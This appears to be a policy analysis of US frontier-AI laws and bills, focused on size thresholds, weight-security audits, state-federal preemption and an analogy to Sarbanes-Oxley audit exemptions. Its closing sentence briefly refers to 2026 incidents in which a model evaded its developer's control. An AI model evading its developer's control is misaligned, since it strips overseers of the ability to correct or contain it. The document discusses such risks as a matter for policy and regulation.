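| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Basic duties | Framework and outside review |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | All duties, because of its spending | All duties, because of its AI revenue |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | All duties, if the bill keeps the framework's test | All duties, if the bill keeps the framework's test |
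| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Covered only if one system meets both conditions |

Under the FRONTIER Act, neither laboratory A nor laboratory B has to secure its weights, because each meets only one of the two thresholds for a large developer. A spends $4.5 billion over three years, more than four times the spending threshold, but its $20 million in revenue is below the $50 million revenue threshold. B has $1.8 billion in revenue, 36 times the threshold, but its $390 million in spending is too low. California would require B to have a framework today, and the July bill would displace much of that state duty without replacing it with a federal one.

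Either laboratory could afford the hypothetical $10 million security programme used earlier to illustrate fixed costs, which would cost 1.7% of B's revenue or 0.7% of A's spending.

The Kill Switch Act would apply to B only if a single system brought in at least $500 million of its income and B spent more than $100 million on computing to train that system. That $100 million is over three-quarters of B's development budget for a year. The bill would not cover B if its income were spread across several models that each brought in less than $500 million.

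Changing "and" to "or" would not be enough to fix the FRONTIER Act. A frontier developer with $18 million a year in revenue and modest spending would then count as large, and a $1 million audit would take more than 5% of its revenue. The revenue threshold can be that low only because the spending condition protects small companies. A version with "or" would need a higher revenue threshold, something like Anthropic's $500 million a year. Combined with the bill's spending condition of $1 billion over three years, that threshold would cover both A and B and leave the small developer in the lowest tier.

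### The objection to 10^25

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made the most prominent attack on Anthropic's threshold. On October 17 he asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post.

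Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The threshold will also become cheaper to reach. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price used earlier to illustrate SB 1047, a run of 10^25 costs $10 million. If the price halves twice, the same run costs $2.5 million, which many startups could afford.

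But under Anthropic's June framework, a startup that met the compute threshold by training a model with 10^25 operations would still be exempt unless it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Most Silicon Valley companies do neither. Falling computing prices would not change this, because they reduce what a company has to spend. The objection is therefore strong only if the leaked bill dropped the framework's dollar conditions or made them easy to change later. The second possibility deserves some attention because the framework calls for yearly reviews of the criteria and suggests a future test based on capability, which could reach small companies with dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering thresholds would protect startups from that kind of expansion, but with the drawback described above.

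Anthropic does not appear to have answered Sacks publicly. It promised lawmakers a revision that week, but Stanciuc reports that the revision concerned the wording on state laws, which the company admitted was "not precise enough". If the two dollar conditions are in the bill, Anthropic could settle most of the argument by publishing the clause that contains them.

### Trahan's revision

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act for the new majority. On November 19 she released a section-by-section summary of her changes but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As summarized, the bill would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident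 reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

None of these reported changes alters the three tiers or the rule that thresholds can only rise. That is weak evidence that the tiers and the rule will survive, since news reports concentrated on the fight over state law and the bill's text could still contain new figures. Wider incident reporting would affect A and B even if the tiers stay the same, because every frontier developer has to report incidents. It is less clear which developers would need audits of AI systems that build other AI systems. If Trahan assigns these audits to large developers, as the July bill does with its existing audit, a laboratory like A could automate most of its research without such an audit.

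The Senate may produce another size test. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill but had not released its text. Someone quoted by Semafor considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

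## A small-company exemption from US audit rules: measured effects

Nobody has measured the effects of size thresholds in AI laws, because the state laws are new and Congress has not passed the federal bills. Under US audit law, larger public companies have had to pay an outside auditor to test their internal financial controls since 2004, while many smaller ones have not, and economists have compared the two groups.

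Internal controls are the routines that prevent errors and fraud in a company's accounts, such as not letting the employee who approves a payment also record it. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting failures at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess its controls each year, and section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to test the controls and report on that assessment. The exemption covers only section 404(b), so managers of an exempt company must still publish an assessment, but no outsider has to check it. California and Illinois give a broader exemption to small AI developers, who don't have to write a framework at all.

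### How the exemption grew

The main measure of size is public float, the market value of the shares held by investors other than directors and controlling owners. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, repeatedly postponed the rule for companies with a float below $75 million until Congress permanently exempted them, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

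| Date | Change | Companies that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | The SEC repeatedly postpones section 404 | Float below $75 million |
| 2010 | Congress makes the exemption from section 404(b) permanent | The same |
| 2012 | Congress exempts newly listed "emerging growth companies" for up to five years | Annual revenue below a limit that is now $1.235 billion, with some other conditions |
| 2020 | The SEC adds a revenue test | Revenue below $100 million and float below $700 million |
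| 2026 (proposed) | The SEC would exempt all but the largest established companies | Float below $2 billion, or less than five years of reporting to the SEC |

The 2020 change was meant for companies such as biotechnology firms, which can spend years developing a product before they sell anything. An AI laboratory with rich investors and no sales is in a similar position. But low revenue is a better reason for leniency in accounting than in AI security, because it limits how much revenue a company can misreport.

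The 2026 proposal would widen the exemption far more than the earlier changes did. About 81% of reporting companies would qualify, though they account for about 6.5% of the market's total float, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the plan, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the audit, or 58% of those that need it now. One of them is GE Vernova, an energy company with a float of $144 billion, which would qualify because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago. The plan was not yet final on November 5, when the law firm Seyfarth described it in *Less Is More?* (2026).

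### What the audit costs

Auditors don't normally bill for control tests separately, so the Government Accountability Office measured how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that in a sample of 98 companies between 2019 and 2023, the median fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies. An estimate from the accounting industry is similar. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, cites a Financial Times report that audit firms could lose more than $400 million in fees under the SEC's plan, or about $250,000 for each of Georgiev's 1,600 companies.

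These figures exclude the time company staff spend on the audit. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Companies have a reason to estimate high if they want to keep the exemption, and audit firms also have a reason to praise the audit.

The audit cost more for companies that had to comply in the first few years than for those that became subject to it later. A study that GAO reviewed found that fees rose by more than 50% for companies that became subject to section 404(b) between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for companies already subject to it. In 2007 regulators revised the auditing standard to remove procedures they considered unnecessary, and auditors gained experience. The samples differ too much to show exactly how much the cost fell.

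Part of the audit's cost is fixed, as supporters of the exemption claim. In *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) found that smaller companies pay proportionately more for the control audit, even under the revised standard. They consider this some support for the exemption but note that it does not prove the audit costs small companies more than it is worth.

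### Companies that stayed small

A company can avoid the audit by keeping its float below $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2007) tested whether companies did so in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*. They compared exempt companies with companies worth $150 million or less that were already subject to the rule. The second group had little reason to aim for a float just under $75 million, because for most of the period they could become exempt only if their float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years.

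To help separate the rule's effect from ordinary differences between small and slightly larger companies, the researchers made the same comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the rule existed, sorting companies by the later definitions. Their data covered 6,946 company-years (one company observed for one year). After the SEC began postponing the rule for small companies, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to the comparison group, to have a float below $75 million a year later. Most exempt companies were far below that threshold (the median float was about $25 million), so the effect was probably larger for companies close to it.

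Exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter before the SEC's annual one-day test of their float. Some of these steps only moved the share price for a few weeks, but lower investment can reduce a company's growth. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny.

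More recent research uses the same behaviour to estimate what rules cost. If a company could have grown to a float of $78 million but stops at $74 million, the growth it gives up indicates how much it would pay to avoid the rule. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found unusually many companies just below the thresholds of three disclosure and governance rules. They estimate that complying with each rule costs companies near its threshold between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value, or $1.2 million to $1.8 million for a company worth $100 million. That is well above the audit fee increase GAO found. Staff time and managers' dislike of scrutiny may account for some of the difference, since companies would also limit their growth to avoid these.

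The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public. The number of companies filing domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. Ewens and colleagues conclude that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in public companies. Their finding weakens this argument for a wider exemption.

### Saved fees and hidden weaknesses

In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated both in dollars. For the savings, they compared how much audit fees had risen since 2003 at exempt and non-exempt companies. They then looked for exempt companies that had misreported the state of their internal controls, and estimated the cost of leaving the weaknesses uncorrected.

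| Effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Estimate | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million | Shareholders of all exempt companies |
| Lower operating performance because weaknesses went uncorrected | $719 million | Shareholders of the companies that misreported |
| Fall in market value that came late because weaknesses were undisclosed | $935 million | Shareholders of the companies that misreported |

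Adding the two losses together and comparing the $1.65 billion total with the $388 million in savings would be misleading. The $935 million is a delayed fall in share prices, so much of it is a transfer from people who bought shares at too high a price to people who sold before the fall. The $719 million is closer to a real loss and is almost twice the savings. It is less certain than the savings, because fees appear in company accounts, while the researchers had to estimate how the companies would have performed if an auditor had found the weaknesses.

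Other research is more favourable to the exemption. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of the $75 million threshold and found that compliance made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small companies. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, used the same threshold and found that companies subject to section 404 produced fewer patents, which other inventors cited less. The effect was stronger at companies short of money.

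These results don't directly contradict those of Ge and colleagues. While the SEC was postponing the rule, small companies could put off all of section 404, including the managers' own assessment, so comparisons from that time measure the cost of both duties and include the expensive first years. Ge and colleagues studied only the outside audit, over a longer and mostly later period. Together the findings suggest that section 404 was a heavy burden on small companies at first, and that the permanent exemption from the audit then cost their shareholders more than it saved.

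Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are a more direct sign of error, but the results are mixed. GAO reproduces SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 in which 2.5% of the smallest exempt companies made a serious correction each year, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that had the audit. The rate was 4.0% at emerging growth companies, which are also exempt but tend to be younger. Although the first two rates are similar, the exempt companies may have more undetected errors, because a company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error, and exempt companies go through one fewer check.

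The audit also misses many problems. In another study in GAO's review, auditors had warned of weak controls at 34% of companies that later had to correct their accounts, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. They had given the other 66% a favourable opinion.

### What carries over to AI security

The evidence on fixed costs applies only in part to AI audits. These audits would also take a larger share of a small developer's budget, but $219,000 is only about 0.2% of the $100 million that a training run of 10^26 operations costs at the price used earlier. A security audit would probably cost more, since a financial auditor tests controls while already examining the company's accounts, and most AI developers have no comparable security audit to build on. Even at five times the price, the audit would be about 1% of the training run's cost. A small public company worth $75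 million could absorb such a bill much less easily.

The fall in costs after 2007 is a reason to give smaller AI developers more time to comply instead of a permanent exemption. The audit requirement could apply to them once auditors have gained experience with larger clients. But the delay could become permanent, as it did for small companies under section 404(b). Companies that have never paid for an audit have a reason to ask for another extension, so a legislature that wants the delay to end would have to write the end date into the law.

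Managers could time bad news to lower a float measured on a single day, but an AI developer can't hold down a whole year's revenue as easily. It can more easily stay under the compute threshold. If AI developers behave like the companies that Gao and colleagues studied, regulators should expect models trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. Averaging over a longer period, as the SEC now proposes for float, would not help, because the compute threshold applies to a single model.

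Ge and colleagues' finding about hidden weaknesses is probably the most relevant to AI. Managers of exempt companies had a legal duty to assess their controls, and some still reported that weak controls were sound. A small AI developer that assesses its own defences has similar reasons to be optimistic. An outside check would find some weaknesses, though the record of financial auditors suggests it could miss many.

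The effect of exempting small AI developers from security audits would be much harder to measure. Accounting errors often come to light eventually, and researchers had thousands of companies to compare. Thefts of model weights may never be noticed, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose that five audited developers each have a 2% chance of a theft every year and five exempt ones each have a 4% chance. Over ten years, the expected number of thefts is one in the audited group and two in the exempt group. Even if every theft became known, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

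The comparison fails most clearly on who bears the loss from a mistake. When an exempt company's controls fail, the loss falls largely on people who chose to buy its shares. They can spread their money over many companies, or pay less for the shares of one without an audit. GAO cites research suggesting that investors do demand a larger discount on the shares of emerging growth companies when they first list. An exempt company can also buy the audit voluntarily, and since 2020 its annual report has included a box to show whether it did. A similar disclosure would cost small AI developers little and would help their customers and investors, but people harmed by a stolen model may have no dealings with its developer.

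Shareholders' losses are also limited to the value of their shares, so exempting 81% of companies puts at most 6.5% of the market's float directly at risk. The harm from stolen model weights has no such limit. Suppose a theft would cost a small developer $50 million and do $1 billion in damage to everyone else. A $1 million yearly audit would be worth buying for the developer only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by at least two percentage points. If the public's losses count too, a cut of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough. An exemption that leaves the choice to the developer would therefore let it refuse many audits that would benefit society more than they cost, even if it judged its own interests perfectly.

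## When state law gives way to federal rules

A developer can also have fewer obligations under a state law when a federal rule takes its place. SB 53 lets developers report incidents under a federal rule that California has approved, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. California controls the reporting option and can end it, but Congress controls preemption, and the two versions of preemption now under discussion would treat small developers very differently.

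### California's clause on incident reports

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Under the same section, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for the state reporting requirements. The Legislature wrote "may" and set no deadline, so developers can't force the office to designate anything.

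A federal document has to pass two tests. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The second test would probably exclude an ordinary data breach rule, even one with a shorter deadline, because its purpose is to protect customer records. The document does not have to require any report to California.

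A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule declares this to the office. It then counts as complying with California's section to the extent that it follows the federal rule. It can withdraw the declaration at any time and return to the state's rule.

A developer that breaks the federal rule after making the declaration violates SB 53, even if the rule is guidance that no federal agency could enforce. Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance with a five-day reporting deadline, California designates it, and a developer opts in. A report on the tenth day would then violate state law, although it would have met California's own 15-day deadline. A developer therefore has little reason to opt for voluntary guidance unless it is easier to follow, and the equivalence test makes that unlikely. The clause is more useful to developers that must file a federal report anyway.

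The office must cancel a designation if the federal document stops meeting the tests. California could cause this by tightening its own rule. If legislators adopted the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's expert panel proposed in November, a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline might no longer be equivalent, and developers that relied on it would have to report twice.

### What the clause saves and what it costs the state

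Filing one report instead of two saves a developer little work, because California requires only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short statement describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The greater benefit is that the developer has only one deadline and one definition to follow while its engineers are dealing with the incident. This helps small laboratories most, since the same few people may be both responding to the incident and reporting it.

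The clause does not affect the duty to secure model weights. That duty is part of the frontier AI framework, which is in a different section, and complying with a federal rule cannot replace it. SB 53 also states that its duties apply in addition to those in other laws. A large developer that already met a strict federal security standard could describe that standard in its framework, but it would still have to publish the framework and follow it.

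A smaller developer that broke the chosen federal rule would violate SB 53 but would not be fined, because the Act's penalties apply only to large developers. Its safety staff would gain whistleblower protection for reporting the breach, because SB 53 protects reports of any violation of the Act.

California would lose information if developers reported incidents only to the federal government. Those incidents would be missing from the Office of Emergency Services' yearly summaries unless a federal agency or a member of the public passed them on. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Since designation is optional, the office could decline to designate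 any federal rule whose administrators would not share the reports they receive.

The office does not appear to have designated any document so far. Illinois's engrossed text has a similar clause but also requires the federal rule to include comparable audits. California's clause is easier to satisfy because it covers only incident reports. New York's position is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes the RAISE Act's safety disclosures, incident reports and new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It does not mention a clause on federal substitutes, though a summary that short could easily omit one.

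### The voluntary federal regime

California has had little to designate, because federal oversight of frontier models is voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of these models, according to a FedScoop report cited in Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's testing body. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement. Its appropriation is $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The June discussion draft would have written CAISI into law, authorised $100 million a year for it and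 let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale. Even with more money, testing what a model can do would reveal little about how well its developer protects the weights.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. All six companies are large, so the accord includes no commitments from smaller developers.

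None of these three measures binds developers. They are also not obvious candidates for California's clause, because descriptions of them cover testing and internal controls but do not mention a duty to report incidents.

State law can still give a voluntary federal arrangement some legal force. If a large developer writes in its framework that it will submit each new model to CAISI, SB 53 requires it to do so and allows a fine of up to $1 million if it doesn't. The developer can drop the commitment by changing its framework and publishing a justification within 30 days. A smaller developer has no framework, so SB 53 would not make its promise to cooperate with CAISI binding in this way.

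### Federal pressure without a statute

The administration has also tried to displace state laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

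Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. SB 53 gives way only "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so whether it gives way depends largely on whether a court would find that any of these measures preempts it.

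States may weaken or abandon AI legislation before a court rules on it. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending. Utah's frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House told a senate leader it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The timing does not prove that federal pressure caused either outcome. California, New York and Illinois have kept their frontier AI laws.

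In March 2026, the White House set out the AI legislation it wanted from Congress. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), its framework would preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens." The White House opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and prefers existing regulators and industry-led standards. If Congress followed the framework, a standard that companies wrote for themselves might replace a state's weight-security duty.

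### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The June discussion draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Its federal transparency and audit rules would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would have overridden so much state law. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the ban on state regulation.

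The FRONTIER Act narrowed the freeze in July and made it permanent. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws section 9 targets.

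A state might argue that the word "new" protects obligations already in force when the bill passes. But the three laws the sponsors list as targets already exist, which suggests that the bill would override existing obligations too. "New" may mean anything beyond the federal duties.

A second uncertainty is about weight security, which is not one of the three areas. SB 53 addresses it through a published framework, which is easy to classify as transparency. A state law that directly required reasonable protection against theft, as SB 1047 would have done, might survive preemption because it regulates the protection itself. A developer would argue that Congress had already covered the subject by requiring frameworks to address it. If the state won, it could apply the duty to developers of every size.

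Section 9 protects "AI developers", a much wider group than the frontier developers the bill regulates. A company that trains its largest model with 5×10^25 operations would have no duties under the federal bill, and no state could require it to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or report a theft of weights. The same would be true of any company the Under Secretary exempted by raising the federal thresholds.

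For developers above 10^26 operations but outside the federal upper tiers, the effect depends on revenue. The table compares three cases, including Laboratory B from the earlier example, which earns $600 million and spends $130 million on AI development each year.

| Developer | California law today | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's floor, if the federal tiers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
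| Frontier developer with $50 million in revenue | Basic transparency report and incident reports | Federal transparency and incident reports, with fines | The same federal duties, plus any stricter state ones |
| Laboratory B | Framework that covers weight security | Federal transparency and incident reports, but no framework | Federal duties, plus California's framework if that counts as more protective |
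| Company with no model above 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties, and states cannot add any in the three areas | No federal duties, but states can add their own |

The smallest frontier developers would face stricter rules on incidents under the U.S. House bill, but they would have more freedom in what they say about safety. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer from making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The House bill forbids only knowingly false statements in a transparency report, on subjects the report must cover. A small developer that exaggerated its defences in a sales brochure would not break the federal rule, though a state might still prosecute it under general consumer law.

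Section 9 would leave states some power to enforce the federal rules. Under the July text, a state attorney general can opt in to receive incident reports and can sue over violations of the transparency and reporting duties. The U.S. attorney general may intervene, and a federal suit over the same violation pauses the state's case. California could therefore seek federal fines from a small developer that hid a theft, which it can't do under SB 53.

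### Trahan's federal floor

Trahan's outline of November 19 would turn section 9 into a floor, preempting state laws weaker than the federal bill and preserving more protective ones. The outline would also expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. If that last power covered every frontier developer, officials could act on poorly guarded model weights at a small laboratory without having to find that a catastrophe was imminent. The scope of that power will be unknown until Trahan releases the full text.

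Someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", and the result could depend on how they compare the laws, as Laboratory B's case shows. For B, SB 53 is stricter than the FRONTIER Act on frameworks but weaker on incident reports, and it requires no developer to undergo an audit. If courts compared the laws one duty at a time, California's framework requirement would survive and its incident rule would give way. If they compared whole statutes, they might find SB 53 weaker overall and strike it all down, including the duty that made B address weight security. A clear clause would need to require courts to compare the laws duty by duty and developer by developer.

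A federal floor would also affect California's deemed-compliance clause. If the federal incident rule displaced California's weaker one, the clause would have no use, because there would be no state incident rule for developers to opt out of. It would matter again if California made its own rule strict enough to survive and then identified a federal rule that matched it.

SB 53 might move towards the federal size tiers even without preemption. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must align them with definitions in federal law as far as California's purposes allow. If the legislature adopted a recommendation based on the FRONTIER Act's tiers, B could stop counting as a large developer. But the department could decline to recommend those tiers because B is well resourced.

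### The case for one rulebook

CCIA, a technology trade association, has published the largest estimate of the fiscal benefit of preemption. In November 2025, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

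More than 90% of the saving depends on how much faster businesses would adopt AI and how much more they would produce as a result. If the Treasury collected about 17 cents of every extra dollar of output, $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion in extra output. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 1% of the American economy each year, which is a large effect to attribute to removing state rules.

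The estimate also covers far more than frontier security. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and most of them do not concern frontier models. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers and places no requirements on a hospital or shop that uses their models, so it is unlikely to slow adoption much. Laws on hiring software or chatbots might slow it more, but the FRONTIER Act's exceptions would leave many of those in place. The $600 billion figure is therefore almost useless for estimating what section 9 would save, and it does not measure developers' compliance costs.

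At a Washington panel on December 1, CCIA president Matt Schruers warned that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses and drive some services out of certain states, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His examples were age checks that conflict with privacy rules and differing definitions of AI products. These are real problems for a company that sells online services, but the three frontier laws share most of their definitions and already exempt small developers from their most expensive duties.

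The cost of complying with separate state laws could grow if many more states passed frontier AI laws. Suppose each state's law costs a developer with $50 million in revenue $50,000 a year in legal work. Replacing three state laws with one federal law that costs the same as a single state law would save the developer $100,000 a year, or 0.2% of revenue. Replacing 20 would save $950,000, or 1.9%. Even then, states could spare developers most of the cost by accepting one another's reports.

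OpenAI has suggested another way to get uniform rules, in which states pass matching laws that serve as a national standard until Congress acts. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism." OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the negotiations over Illinois's law while CCIA was asking Congress to override state rules.

The argument for a single rulebook has some support among the states too. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took a similar position on November 22. The governors said that Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope, while states keep room to govern how people use AI. The theft of a frontier model's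 weights is closer to a national or international risk than to a question of how people use AI.

### The case for keeping stricter state rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, argues that SB 53 would be a poor choice for a single national rule because it lacks a way to verify compliance and sets no minimum standard. A company could in effect state that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Even a developer that finds a serious danger in one of its own models has no duty under the Act to reduce it.

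ARI also argues that the same text would do more harm in federal law than in California law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake quickly, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to change which developers and models the law covers, and to act in an emergency.

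The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these objections with audits, minimum requirements for frameworks and emergency orders. It only partly addresses the objection about updating, because the agency can raise thresholds but not lower them.

ARI's main complaint about the new bill, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, is that it would override state laws immediately, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines would leave a gap even for simpler duties. If it became law on March 1, 2027, the government would have until August 28 to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish frameworks. For up to a year, OpenAI and Anthropic could be free of California's framework duty without yet having a federal one, and all developers would briefly be exempt from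 weight security requirements.

Drafters could easily fix this by keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases, asked for this change. The delay would place little burden on large developers because they already comply with SB 53.

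Representative Ted Lieu accepts the case for federal rules. In December 2025 he said Congress could displace state laws once it had set a "reasonable standard", and in November 2026 he asked the industry whether it would rather deal with the federal government or 50 states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he would nevertheless reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards, and that he is drafting a bill that would set minimum standards for AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

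At the December panel, Butler proposed that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them. The choice between a floor and a ceiling would then matter less on the day the law passed, because few state rules would be stricter, but it would matter again as soon as the technology changed. A state that discovered a new danger at small developers could act under a floor, and other states could copy it, but under a ceiling it would have to wait for Congress. The flexibility of a floor would leave industry less certain about future rules.

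### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by the time the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, it expires and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Democratic majorities make a federal ceiling less likely, since Trahan has abandoned it and Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair on November 18, opposes it.

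A federal floor still faces obstacles. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could also veto a bill that left strict state laws in place. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone voted, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

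Until Congress acts, state law governs, and states may pass more of it. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of the failed frontier bill, plans to reintroduce it, although he told the December panel that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal responsibility. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter Congress in January with a proposal for federal safety standards verified by outsiders.

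## Defence contracts: extending existing cybersecurity standards to AI developers

Congress has already legislated on the theft of model weights, but only for companies that supply AI to the military. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department buys and to make contractors follow it. The framework must build on existing cybersecurity standards. This deference is binding because those standards become conditions of the contract.

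### Whom section 1513 covers

The rules under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) apply to any company that has agreed with the defence department, by contract or otherwise, to develop, deploy, store or host an AI system that the department acquires. They set no threshold for revenue, spending, headcount or training compute. They would cover a ten-person startup that runs an image-recognition model for the Army, but not a laboratory that has the world's most capable model and no defence contract.

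The law defines a covered system to include its weights, source code, training data, details of how it was developed, and the software for evaluating it, so the contractor has to protect all of these. But the department must have acquired the system, so the law does not clearly cover a developer's next model while it is still in training. A developer that licenses its model to a larger contractor may also fall outside the law, because it has no agreement with the department. The department could cover these developers by requiring contractors to include the same terms in their agreements with suppliers.

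The law names several threats: insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering by adversaries, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It also calls for continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It does not list a model that evades its developer's control, which was the danger in the best-known incidents of 2026.

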